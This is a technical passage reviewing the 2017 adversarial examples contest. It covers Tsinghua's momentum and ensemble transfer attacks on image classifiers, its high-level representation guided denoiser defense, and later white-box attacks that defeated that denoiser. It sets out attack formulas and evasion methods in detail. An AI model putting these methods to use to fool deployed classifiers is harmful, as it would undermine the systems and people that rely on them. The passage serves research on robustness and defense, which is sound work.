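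The paper's appendix comes close to a direct test. Dong and colleagues limited the L2 norm instead of the largest single change, and used versions of the attacks suited to that limit. When attacks made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, the one-step attack succeeded on 41.0% of images, the iterative attack on 39.9% and the momentum attack on 67.6%. But the perturbations could still differ in length within the shared limit. If each step is again 1/T of the allowed distance, an attack reaches the limit only by moving in a straight line, so the plain iterative attack probably still produced shorter perturbations. A fair comparison would rescale them to the same length before testing. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) later examined perturbation length for attacks that share a limit on the largest change.

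### Three ways to fuse networks

Momentum alone had little success against the defended networks, so the team combined it with the ensemble approach of Liu and colleagues. The attack works by increasing a single loss, and K networks can be combined to produce that loss at three stages of the computation. Let lₖ be the logits of network k, pₖ its probabilities, and wₖ its weight, where the weights sum to one.

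Fusion in logits:  J = −log softmax(Σₖ wₖ lₖ(x)) at class y

Fusion in predictions:  J = −log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y | x)

Fusion in loss:  J = −Σₖ wₖ log pₖ(y | x)

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of the field, credits Liu and colleagues with fusion in predictions and Dong and colleagues with the other two.

To compare them, Dong and colleagues held out one of the four ordinary networks and attacked the other three with equal weights at ε = 16. The table shows MI-FGSM's success rate, in percent, on the held-out model under each scheme, with I-FGSM under logit fusion for comparison.

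| Hold-out model | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, predictions | MI-FGSM, loss | I-FGSM, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 72.1 |
| Inception v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 | 54.4 |
| ResNet v2-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 | 43.5 |

Logit fusion did best on every hold-out model, whether the attack was FGSM, I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. With MI-FGSM, it beat the next-best scheme by a modest 2.6 to 4.6 points, whereas momentum added 16 to 26 points. Dong and colleagues also described logit fusion as consistently better on the attacked networks themselves, which is nearly right. With ResNet v2-152 held out, fusion in predictions was ahead by a fraction of a point for both iterative attacks.

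Their reason for preferring logits was rather vague. Logits, they wrote, capture the logarithmic relationships between the predicted probabilities, so a fused model contains finer detail about all its members. The formulas permit a more specific account. Write out the softmax, and the logit-fused loss turns out to equal the loss-fused one plus an extra term:

log Σⱼ Πₖ pₖ(j | x)^wₖ

where j runs over all the classes. This term is zero when the networks give identical probabilities and negative when they differ. An attack that raises the logit-fused loss therefore gains by making the networks agree on the same wrong answer.

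Suppose that two networks with equal weights both give the true class a probability of 0.1. If both give 0.8 to "panda", all three schemes yield a loss of 2.30. If one gives 0.8 to "panda" and 0.1 to "bear" while the other does the reverse, fusion in predictions and in loss still yield 2.30, but logit fusion yields only 1.90. Maximizing the loss under logit fusion therefore favors mistakes that the networks share, which seem more likely to extend to another network than unrelated mistakes. This may be why logit fusion transferred better, though the experiments did not test it.

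Team FatFingers, which placed third in the targeted track, preferred a different way of combining models, but it compared fewer options. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the team tried fusion in loss and fusion in predictions for targeted attacks, and fusion in loss did better for a given number of iterations. FatFingers explained that averaging the probabilities puts every network inside one logarithm, which entangles their contributions and makes the loss hard to optimize. Fusion in loss keeps the networks separate, and its loss is an upper bound on the other (by Jensen's inequality).

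A targeted attack shows how much this can matter. Suppose one of five equally weighted networks already gives the target label a probability near one, while the other four give it a probability of one in a million. Fusion in predictions averages these to 0.2, a loss of only 1.6. Each network's weight in the gradient is proportional to the probability it already gives the target, so the other four have almost no influence. Fusion in loss gives a loss of about 11, nearly all of it from those four, so the attack keeps trying to raise their probabilities for the target.

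In a non-targeted attack the weighting is reversed, so the networks that still recognize the true class get more weight. In these attacks, fusion in predictions did slightly better than fusion in loss on the hold-out models in 11 of Dong and colleagues' 12 comparisons. The two teams' results are therefore compatible. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) still adopted logit fusion, citing its simplicity and effectiveness.

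### What momentum and the ensemble each contributed

With Inception v3 as the target, momentum and the ensemble helped about equally. The best single surrogate, Inception ResNet v2, gave I-FGSM a success rate of 37.8%. Adding momentum raised it to 69.8%, attacking three networks without momentum raised it to 72.1%, and doing both raised it to 87.9%. The results were similar with Inception v4 as the target. The best single surrogate reached 22.8% with I-FGSM and the best with momentum reached 62.1%, while the ensemble reached 61.0% without momentum and 81.2% with it.

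Many of the contest's defenses used adversarial training, so the more relevant experiment held out one of the three adversarially trained networks and attacked the other six for 20 iterations. The table again gives the percentage of images that fooled the held-out network.

| Hold-out model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training (3) | 15.4 | 18.6 | 37.6 |
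| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training (4) | 15.0 | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 |

Dong and colleagues wrote that they were the first to show that such networks were vulnerable to black-box attacks. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, the most damaging transferred attack had raised the error rate of the same Inception ResNet v2 by less than seven percentage points. The 23.3% here is a much larger effect, because the network had labelled all of the images correctly before the attack.

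The word "vulnerable" needs qualifying, because the defended networks resisted most of the attacks and the conditions favored the attacker. Each hold-out model closely resembled some of the six surrogates. For instance, when the target was one of the defended Inception v3 networks, the attacker had access to the other, which has the same architecture and nearly the same training. Under a limit on the L2 norm, which lets an attacker change some pixels much more than others, the success rates on the three networks rose to about 60%.

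Sangxia Huang's runner-up attack, which used random warping instead of momentum, apparently did better on the two defended Inception v3 networks, fooling them about 60% of the time at the same ε. The comparison is rough because the surrogates differed and Huang chose images that the ordinary Inception v3 classified correctly, without checking that the defended networks did too. But it agrees with the contest's worst-case scores, where Huang's attack was well ahead of TSAIL's.

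### The two entries

The team had no reason to hold out any networks for the contest, so its non-targeted entry attacked eight at once, four of them adversarially trained. The targeted entry used fewer networks and more iterations, and it switched between two configurations depending on the ε the organizers drew for the batch. Both entries fused the networks' logits and used μ = 1. The table lists each network's weight.

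| Network | Non-targeted | Targeted, ε below 8 | Targeted, ε of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1/7.25 | 1/3 | 4/11 |
| Inception v4 | 1/7.25 | – | – |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 1/7.25 | – | – |
| ResNet v2-101 or v2-152 | 1/7.25 | – | – |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 0.25/7.25 | – | 1/11 |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training (3) | 1/7.25 | – | 1/11 |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training (4) | 1/7.25 | – | 1/11 |
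| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 1/7.25 | 2/3 | 4/11 |
| Iterations | 10 | 40 | 20 |

The two published descriptions differ on one network. The CVPR paper lists the 152-layer ResNet v2, while the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, which the Tsinghua team helped to write, lists the 101-layer version. The introduction to the team's code release, *Non Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, mentions eight models but doesn't list them. The smaller network would have saved time, but neither description mentions a substitution. The network had a weight of less than 14%, so the choice can hardly have changed much.

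All three configurations compute between 80 and 100 gradients per image (eight networks for ten iterations, two for 40 or five for 20). This suggests the limit of 500 seconds per batch forced the team to choose between more networks and more iterations. The team used more networks for non-targeted attacks and more iterations for targeted ones, especially at ε = 4. That was the only perturbation limit below 8 that the organizers used, and it leaves the least room to steer an image to a chosen label.

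The targeted entry also changed the algorithm:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, t) / std(∇ₓJ(xₜ, t))

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · clip(round(gₜ₊₁), −2, 2)

In the loss, t is the target label, and the program subtracts the step, as in any targeted attack. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the entries of each gradient a typical size of about 1. The program then rounds each entry of the running total to the nearest whole number and limits it to the range −2 to 2. A pixel value with a total of 0.3 does not change, one with 0.8 moves by α, and one with 3.1 moves by 2α.

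The ordinary sign step moves every pixel value by the same amount, regardless of how much it affects the result. The team wrote that five possible moves gave the attack a larger space to search. If the entries of the first gradient followed a bell curve, about 38% of pixel values would not move in the first step. The difference probably fades as the attack goes on, because the running total grows and more of its entries reach the cut-off, where the rule would act much like a sign step of double size. If α was again ε/T, these steps could change a pixel value by more than ε, so the change had to be cut back to ε, which the organizers' own check would have done anyway.

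### Why the targeted score is not a measure of transfer

The team designed the targeted entry on the assumption that its examples would not transfer, since none had done so in its own tests. *Targeted Adversarial Attack*, dongyp13's code page for the entry, adds that other teams' submissions supported this finding. It suggests that, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, the boundary between any two of them may not have the same properties in different networks. A non-targeted attack only has to leave the region of the true class, whose edges Liu and colleagues had found to line up fairly well across networks, but a targeted attack has to reach one particular region among the other 999, which may lie in a different direction for each network.

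The paper reports a little more success, but with perturbations three times as large as the contest's maximum. At ε = 48, Dong and colleagues attacked six networks for 20 iterations and counted how often the hold-out model gave the chosen label. When the hold-out model was an ordinary network, MI-FGSM succeeded on 11.4% to 17.6% of images, at least about twice I-FGSM's rate. When it was an adversarially trained network, MI-FGSM's success rate never exceeded 0.9%, although the attack succeeded almost every time on the six networks it had access to. Dong and colleagues left targeted attacks on adversarially trained hold-out networks as an open problem.

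The winning score of 0.402, averaged over the 105 defenses that counted, is about what an attack would get by succeeding every time against 42 of them and never against the other 63. The actual results were surely more mixed, since some defenses averaged several networks and others filtered the image first. But an attack whose examples did not transfer could score only against a defense that relied on one of the attack's own networks, or a very similar one, and did not filter the image effectively.

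The same reservation applies, less strongly, to the non-targeted score of 0.782. That attack included the network Tramèr and colleagues had released, so it was closer to an oblivious attack than a black-box one against the many defenses built on that network. The experiments with hold-out models are better evidence of how MI-FGSM performs against a network the attacker has never seen.

### Transfer as generalization

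In the conference paper's closing discussion, Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model. In training, researchers adjust a network's weights to fit a set of images and hope that the network will also work on new ones. In an attack, they adjust the image instead, and the surrogate networks serve as the training data. An example that fools only its surrogates has overfitted, like a network that has memorized its training images, and the hold-out model serves as the test set. On this view, both momentum and the ensemble should help attacks transfer to new models, because momentum and more training data usually help trained networks generalize.

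The comparison also fits Huang's attack, because random warping is a form of data augmentation, which programmers routinely use to stop networks from memorizing their training images. The comparison also suggests a weakness in TSAIL's non-targeted entry. Many of the eight networks that served as its training set were closely related. Four were versions of Inception v3 and two were versions of Inception ResNet v2, and none of the eight had a filter or a random transformation in front of it. An example fitted to these networks would probably do worst against defenses unlike any of them.

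Dong and colleagues predicted from the analogy that other techniques that help networks generalize should also help adversarial examples transfer, though they did not test the analogy. Momentum has since become standard in transfer attacks. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that newer ensemble methods performed significantly worse without MI-FGSM.

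## The winning defense: a denoiser trained on a classifier's internal representations

TSAIL's defense leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network in front of it, which alters each incoming image to undo the attack. Liao and colleagues first trained this network on attacked images, penalizing it for every pixel it failed to restore. The resulting denoiser removed most of the perturbation but did little for accuracy when the attacker had access to the classifier. Their explanation for this led them to develop the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD).

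### Cleaner pixels, the same mistakes

The classifier in these experiments was an ordinary Inception v3. The attacks, both oblivious, were FGSM on that network and I-FGSM on an ensemble that included it. The table gives the results at ε = 16 for two denoisers trained to restore pixels. Pixel error is the average absolute difference from the original image, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

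| Protection | Pixel error under attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% | 58.3% |
| Denoising U-net | 0.0164 | 13.8% | 75.3% |

Pixel error was a poor predictor of whether the classifier would label an image correctly. The U-net cut the error by more than 60%, from about 11 to about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, yet accuracy fell slightly. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-net, but the classifier was far more accurate on its output. At ε = 4, the autoencoder doubled the pixel error, from 0.0177 to 0.0359, while accuracy rose from 14.5% to 51.4%. It probably removed fine detail along with the perturbation, which would also explain why it lowered accuracy on clean images by 18 points.

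To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal responses to an original image and to a changed copy. Let f_l(x) be the list of numbers that layer l outputs for image x. For a changed copy x′, the relative error at that layer is

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

They averaged this over 30 adversarial images at ε = 16. At the pixel level, the U-net's denoised images had a much smaller error than the adversarial ones. But the error grew from layer to layer, which Liao and colleagues called the error amplification effect. At the top layer, it was close to the error of adversarial images with no denoising, and far larger than that of images with random Gaussian noise.

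Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear units may explain why the small perturbation left after denoising can still do harm. When a change follows the signs of a unit's weights, its effect adds up across all n inputs, whereas the effect of a change with random signs mostly cancels out and grows only with √n. With 268,000 inputs, the aligned change has roughly 500 times the effect of the random one. If a denoiser shrinks the aligned change to 40% of its size but leaves its direction the same, the remainder has about 200 times the effect of full-strength random noise.

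The U-net did poorly partly because its corrections were too small. When Liao and colleagues plotted the corrections against the true perturbations, the fitted line had a slope below 1, so the U-net was removing only part of what the attacker had added. In the paper's supplement, they doubled every correction, which brought the slope close to 1. Accuracy at ε = 16 rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 points. The best-balanced version of HGD reached 69.2% on the same attacked images, so doubling the corrections closed about two thirds of the gap. A denoiser trained only on pixels was therefore much closer to working than it appeared in the first comparison.

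### A U-net that predicts the perturbation

An autoencoder passes the image through smaller and smaller layers, then rebuilds it from the smallest one. On large photographs, that layer loses fine detail. The U-net, which Ronneberger and colleagues introduced in 2015 for biomedical images, adds connections that carry the detail at each resolution directly to the layers that rebuild the image.

In TSAIL's version, the downward path has 14 convolutional layers in five blocks. Each layer applies 3 by 3 pixel filters, rescales the results to a standard range and sets negative values to zero. Every block after the first halves the width and height, so an image 299 pixels across shrinks to about 19. The upward path has 11 such layers in four blocks. Each block enlarges the maps it receives, stacks them with maps of the same resolution from the downward path, and filters the two together. A final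 layer turns the result into three numbers per pixel.

These numbers are an estimate of the perturbation, which the program subtracts from the image:

x̂ = x′ − D(x′)

Here x′ is the incoming image, D is the U-net and x̂ is the image that reaches the classifier. Estimating the perturbation is easier than redrawing the photograph. For an unaltered image, D's correct output is zero everywhere, whereas an autoencoder would have to reproduce every detail. Even so, the pixel-trained U-net changed clean images by 0.0150 on average, almost as much as the error it left on attacked ones.

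### Measuring the error inside the classifier

HGD keeps this U-net and changes only the loss. The pixel guided denoiser minimizes ‖x̂ − x‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the denoised and the clean pixels. HGD takes the same sum over the classifier's responses at a high layer l:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

During training, the program runs the classifier on the clean image and on the denoised one, and uses the difference between the two responses at layer l as the loss. It backpropagates this loss through the classifier to the denoiser, and adjusts only the denoiser's weights. Any remaining error that the classifier would amplify therefore produces a large loss, while an error that doesn't affect layer l adds nothing to the loss.

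Liao and colleagues tried three versions:

- **Feature-guided.** The loss compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer. In Inception v3, these are 2,048 maps of 8 by 8 numbers, so they give the denoiser much more detailed guidance than the class scores do.
- **Logits-guided.** The loss compares the logits, which determine the label directly.
- **Class-label-guided.** The loss is the classifier's ordinary cross-entropy on the denoised image.

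Only the class-label-guided version needs a correct label for each photograph. The other two use the classifier's response to the clean image as their target, even when the classifier mislabels that image. The class-label-guided version is also the least constrained, because it can make any change that produces the right label, even if the rest of the classifier's response doesn't match its response to the clean image.

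### Training data and results

To train the denoiser, Liao and colleagues took 30 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and attacked each one in seven ways, which gave 210,000 adversarial images. They computed the attacks on Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and a 50-layer ResNet. Four attacks used FGSM, one on each network and one on all three together. The other three used I-FGSM on all three together, with two, four and eight steps. The perturbation size was a random whole number from 1 to 16.

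They tested the defenses on 10,000 other photographs. The oblivious attacks were FGSM on Inception v3 and four-step I-FGSM on the three training networks. For the black-box attacks, they used the same two methods on Inception v4, which they had not used in training. The baseline is Tramèr and colleagues' Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Defense | Clean | Oblivious, ε = 4 | Oblivious, ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 4 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
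|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel guided denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| HGD, feature-guided | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| HGD, logits-guided | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| HGD, class-label-guided | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

All three versions of HGD beat ensemble adversarial training under every attack, by about ten points or more at ε = 16. Liao and colleagues considered the differences among the versions insignificant and made the logits-guided one their default because it balanced clean and adversarial accuracy well.

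Oddly, the class-label-guided version was more accurate under oblivious attack at ε = 4 (75.8%) than on clean images (74.9%). An attack computed from a class label can leave traces of that label in the perturbation, an effect that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had called label leaking. A denoiser trained on labels may have learned to exploit these traces. That would fit its results on Inception v4 examples, where it did slightly worse than the logits-guided version.

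Liao and colleagues call the oblivious tests "white-box" except in a footnote, though no attacker in those tests knew about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested HGD in a true white-box setting in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* and reduced its accuracy to 0%. In their contest report, Kurakin and colleagues place HGD in a family of image-cleaning defenses already known to fail against attackers who know about them.

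These tests were fairly easy, even for oblivious ones, because the denoiser had been trained on perturbations from the same two attacks. The Inception v4 tests were harder because the surrogate was new, but they still used those two attack methods.

The supplement breaks the averages down by attack and adds a harder black-box test, in which Liao and colleagues attacked five networks together, including Inception v4 and Tramèr's Inception ResNet v2. The next table gives the accuracy in percent at ε = 16.

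| Attack | No defense | Ensemble adversarial training | HGD, logits-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on Inception v3 | 23.9 | 58.3 | 74.2 |
| I-FGSM, 4 steps, on the three training networks | 4.8 | 57.7 | 64.1 |
| FGSM on Inception v4 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 74.0 |
| I-FGSM, 4 steps, on Inception v4 | 34.7 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| FGSM on five networks | 33.6 | 50.2 | 70.5 |
| I-FGSM, 8 steps, on five networks | 22.8 | 59.3 | 59.4 |

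HGD's lead comes mostly from the FGSM tests, where it is 16 to 20 points ahead. The lead is four to six points against I-FGSM in the standard tests, and it disappears against the eight-step attack on five networks. Liao and colleagues summarize the five-network test as a win "by a large margin", but that is true only of the FGSM half. The eight-step attack is also the most similar to the strong contest entries, which were mostly iterative and aimed at several networks.

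HGD took much less computation to train than adversarial training. It needed fewer than 30 passes through 210,000 images on six graphics processors. For adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues report about 280 passes through all of ImageNet, some 1.2 million images, on 50 machines, which is more than 50 times as many images in total. Liao and colleagues concluded that learning to denoise is much easier than learning to denoise and classify at once. The comparison somewhat favors HGD, because the denoiser starts with a trained classifier, while adversarial training also has to produce one.

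Combining the denoiser with adversarial training added little. In the supplement, Liao and colleagues trained a logits-guided denoiser for the adversarially trained Inception v3 and attacked that network instead of the ordinary one. At ε = 16, accuracy was 72.5% under oblivious attack and 72.1% under black-box attack. The ordinary Inception v3 with its own denoiser reached 69.2% and 72.2%.

### Other classifiers and unseen classes

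The logits-guided denoiser also helped a classifier it wasn't trained with. Liao and colleagues trained it with Inception v3, then put it in front of a ResNet. At ε = 16, it raised the ResNet's accuracy on the black-box test images from 48.6% to 72.7%, compared with 74.6% for a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. On the other test set, it raised accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for the ResNet's own denoiser.

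Tests with pairs of classifiers suggest that this transfer has limits. Liao and colleagues trained one denoiser with the ordinary Inception v3 and another with the adversarially trained version, then combined them in several ways. These are the accuracies (%) under oblivious attack, with the logits averaged in each case.

| Combination | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers, no denoiser | 35.6 | 30.0 |
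| First denoiser in front of both classifiers | 75.6 | 71.3 |
| Each denoiser in front of both classifiers | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| Each denoiser in front of its own classifier | 77.4 | 73.4 |

Adding the second denoiser's images for both classifiers gave worse results than using the first denoiser alone. The likely cause is that the second denoiser, which works well with its own classifier, protects the ordinary Inception v3 poorly. Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to perturbations, so a denoiser trained on that classifier's responses doesn't have to remove them as completely. An ordinary classifier would still react to what remains.

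Liao and colleagues also tested whether HGD depends on the subject of the photograph. They trained a logits-guided denoiser on 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. At ε = 16, it raised accuracy from 15.3% to 65.7% under oblivious attack and from 41.7% to 72.2% under black-box attack. Training on all 1,000 classes gave similar results, so the denoiser evidently learns to recognize perturbations more than particular objects. But the classifier that guided it had been trained on all 1,000 classes, so the experiment doesn't establish that the whole defense would work on new kinds of object.

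### More noise and better accuracy

Measured by relative error in the pixels, HGD's denoised images are further from the originals than the adversarial images are. At the classifier's final layer, though, their error is far below that of the adversarial images and close to that of images with random noise. The pixel guided denoiser leaves a small error in the pixels but a large one at the final layer.

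Liao and colleagues plotted the correction that each denoiser made to every pixel value against the perturbation that the attacker had added. A perfect denoiser would put all the points on a line with a slope of 1. For HGD the slope was above 1, so on average it subtracted more than the attacker had added. The points were also widely scattered around the line, which accounts for much of the extra noise.

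The Tsinghua team concluded that HGD does remove adversarial noise, since its corrections correlate strongly with the perturbation. But it also adds a perturbation that pushes the image towards the right answer, so they described it as an "anti-adversarial transformer". It can do this because the loss has no term for the pixels, which lets the denoiser change them in any way that brings the classifier's response closer to the clean one. For example, a linear unit with a thousand inputs can give the right total even when every input is wrong, as long as the errors cancel out.

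This makes the transfer to the ResNet more surprising. A counter-perturbation fitted to Inception v3 could easily have failed on another network, but it worked almost as well on the ResNet. Adversarial perturbations also transfer between networks, and both kinds may transfer because the networks are sensitive to similar patterns of change. Liao and colleagues had expected the denoiser to transfer but did not test this explanation.

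### The contest entry

TSAIL's entry combined four classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser, and averaged their logits. Two of the classifiers, an Inception v3 and the Inception ResNet v2 that served as the contest's baseline, were Tramèr and colleagues' networks, trained with ensemble adversarial training. The others were a 152-layer ResNet and a 101-layer ResNeXt, a related design. The best combination in the paper's supplement also gave each classifier its own denoiser. It is less clear why the entry used features rather than logits to guide the denoisers, since the logits-guided version did slightly better in the paper's tests. The entry's code page, *Guided-Denoise*, provides training programs for both guided and pixel denoisers.

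The team trained these denoisers on different data from those in the main experiments. It took 15,000 photographs and processed each in 14 ways, which again gave 210,000 images, and it kept ε fixed at 16. The paper speaks of 14 kinds of attack, but the list in the supplement includes two that are not attacks:

- the clean image, and the image with every pixel value moved up or down by 16 at random;
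- FGSM on three different choices of network;
- I-FGSM with two, four or eight steps on seven networks, and with two or eight steps on eight networks;
- a four-step attack on eight networks whose steps shrink from 0.4ε to 0.1ε;
- three adaptive attacks on eight networks, which try a quick method first and move on to slower ones, up to 20 steps, until the image fools every network.

The denoisers presumably learned from the clean images to leave unaltered photographs unchanged, and the random noise gave them examples of harmless changes. The eight networks were the same as in TSAIL's non-targeted attack, except for the version of ResNet. The team therefore trained its defense on images much like those its own attack would produce without momentum. This training resembled the contest much more than the paper's main experiments did, since more than half of the attacks in those experiments were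 FGSM.

The entry's public components may have helped attackers less than they would have against an undefended network. Attacks computed on Tramèr's two networks did not account for the denoisers in front of them, and HGD handles such attacks best. The team had also trained the denoisers on images produced by attacking both of these networks, among others.

The entry was also fast. Kurakin and colleagues list a median of 51 seconds per batch of 100 images, about a tenth of the time allowed. The next four defenses took between 87 and 129 seconds. The runner-up took 126 seconds because it classified 30 random versions of each image, while TSAIL's program ran four denoisers and four classifiers once each. A single unprotected Inception ResNet v2 took 17 seconds.

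The 14 training sets contained no momentum attack, although the team was developing one for the other tracks. They also lacked Huang's random warping and images from a trained generator like iwiwi's. The denoisers were first tested against all of these in the final round, where one attack cut the entry's accuracy to 11.8%. Liao and colleagues wrote that HGD's ability depends on how well its training set represents the attacks used against it, and that adding examples from generator networks would probably improve it. They also suggested training another network to produce new attacks while the denoiser learns, so the defense would no longer depend on a fixed list.

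## 2018: the denoiser fails against attackers who know it is there

In the contest, where attackers could not see the defenses, one attack still cut the accuracy of TSAIL's entry to 11.8%. Researchers with full access to the denoiser soon used existing kinds of attack to reduce HGD's accuracy to zero. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues reported this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* in February 2018, and Athalye and Carlini confirmed it in a short note in April.

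### Treating two networks as one

With HGD in place, the classifier f receives x̂ = x′ − D(x′), where D is the U-net. An oblivious attacker computes the gradient of J(f(x′), y), as if the image went straight to the classifier. An attacker who knows about the denoiser computes the gradient of J(f(x̂), y) instead, which the chain rule gives as

∇J = g − (∂D/∂x′)ᵀ g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the denoised image x̂. The second term accounts for the denoiser's reaction, since changing a pixel in x′ also changes what D subtracts. Both terms are easy to compute because the U-net consists of differentiable layers, like the classifier. Training HGD already involves backpropagating a loss through the classifier to the denoiser's weights, and the attacker only has to continue to the pixels.

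Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind therefore treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network and ran PGD on it for at most 100 steps. Their loss was the margin between the true class's logit and the highest other logit. Athalye and Carlini used ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss on the Tsinghua team's released code and trained models. They also made targeted examples that caused the defended classifier to output the chosen label every time.

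The table sets these results beside the figures from the HGD paper.

| Test | ε | Attack takes the denoiser into account | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 4 | No | 75.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | 16 | No | 69.2% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 2 | No | 75% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 2 | Yes | 0% |
| Athalye and Carlini | 4 | Yes | 0% |

The results are consistent because they come from different tests. Liao and colleagues measured how well HGD cleans images made to fool the classifier alone, and Uesato and colleagues got a similar figure on the same kind of test. The zeros come from images made to fool the classifier and denoiser together. The perturbations were also small, with Athalye and Carlini using the smallest ε in the contest and Uesato and colleagues using half that.

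Both groups describe attacks on one denoiser and one classifier, whereas the contest entry averaged the logits of four such pairs. An average of differentiable networks is also differentiable, so the same attack would apply to the entry, though it might have needed more steps or a slightly larger ε.

This weakness had already appeared in 2014, when Gu and Rigazio, whom Liao and colleagues credit with first proposing denoising autoencoders as a defense, tried one on handwritten digits. It worked against attackers who didn't know about it, but as Uesato and colleagues point out, the denoiser and classifier together were more vulnerable to a white-box attack than the classifier alone. HGD's denoiser was trained on a fixed set of images made without it, so its training included no perturbations designed to get past it and gave no protection against such an attack.

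### Robust or only hard to attack

Uesato and colleagues wanted to distinguish defenses that remove adversarial examples from defenses that only make them hard to find. They defined a defense's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case error rate minus its error rate under that attack. Nobody can compute the true worst case for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. HGD's error rate was 25% under the oblivious attack and 100% under PGD on the whole system, so its obscurity to the oblivious attack was at least 75 percentage points.

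Anyone with the model could compute HGD's gradients, so its high scores came from attacks that ignored the denoiser, and not from gradient masking. Two other defenses tested in the same study did block ordinary gradients. One compressed the image with JPEG, which includes rounding, and the other, PixelDefend, ran a long optimization to move each image towards more probable pixel values. To attack these two, Uesato and colleagues estimated the gradient by shifting the image slightly in random directions and comparing the losses.

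Adversarial training held up much better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a network trained on PGD examples kept 47% accuracy against PGD at ε = 8. Only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not the gradient-free attack. HGD was tested on a different dataset, so the results can't be compared directly, but the stronger tests did not reduce every defense's accuracy to zero.

### Is an oblivious attacker worth defending against?

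The Tsinghua team had never claimed that HGD would survive an attack on the whole system. Athalye and Carlini quoted the team's footnote about oblivious attacks and replied that security against such attacks "is not useful". Carlini and Wagner had meant oblivious attacks only as a minimal test. Athalye and Carlini argued that a serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present and try to get around it.

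They added that even a black-box attacker may know which defense is in use and lack only its exact parameters. Carlini and Wagner call this a limited-knowledge attacker. Such an attacker trains a copy of the defense on similar data, attacks the copy with full access, and relies on the attack transferring to the original. The contest's attackers knew much less, so the two sides were using "black-box" for different settings. Training a substitute for HGD would take fairly little compute, but neither Athalye and Carlini nor Uesato and colleagues tried this, so their results of zero accuracy don't show how HGD would do against a limited-knowledge attacker. Athalye and Carlini argued from experience that defenses that fail in the white-box setting also tend to fail in the black-box one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) later tested nine defenses against attackers between the two extremes, and noted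 that most earlier work had focused on white-box attacks.

Liao and colleagues had argued that black-box defenses are more desirable because white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems. The contest organizers, Kurakin and colleagues, took a similar view. They wrote that denoising "can be effective in practice" in the black-box case, and cited TSAIL's win as evidence. They also limited their hopeful conclusion about practical systems to that case. Uesato and colleagues, despite their own result, listed HGD as an example of real progress against black-box attacks.

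The contest scores give each side some support. The most damaging attack caused about 4,400 of the mislabelled images, or 13% of the total for TSAIL's defense. Against the other 144 attacks, the defense averaged 95.9% accuracy. The totals imply that at most 12 of the 145 attacks fooled it on half or more of the images. An attacker who didn't know about the defense and used an ordinary method would very probably have failed.

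But even under the contest's rules, which gave attackers no access to the defense and no queries, the most damaging attack fooled TSAIL's entry on 88% of images. The critics' stronger assumptions therefore don't explain the whole failure. Other defenses had much better worst-case scores than TSAIL's. Knowing about the denoiser still helped attackers a lot. Informed attackers always succeeded at ε of 4 or less, while the contest's attackers mostly failed even though they could usually make larger changes.

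How much this failure matters depends largely on how long a defense can stay secret. The Tsinghua team released its code and models, as researchers normally do, and this let Athalye and Carlini attack them directly. The contest's baseline network had lost its early lead after a similar release. A company could keep its defense private but would find it harder to prevent queries. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a spammer who alters an image to get past a social network's filter. The spammer can see whether the post stays up, which amounts to a query, and can try again. The critics therefore seem right that the oblivious setting is too weak a basis for calling a defense secure. The contest result remains good evidence on the narrower question of how an unpublished defense fares against attacks not designed for it.

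### The runner-up's random resizing

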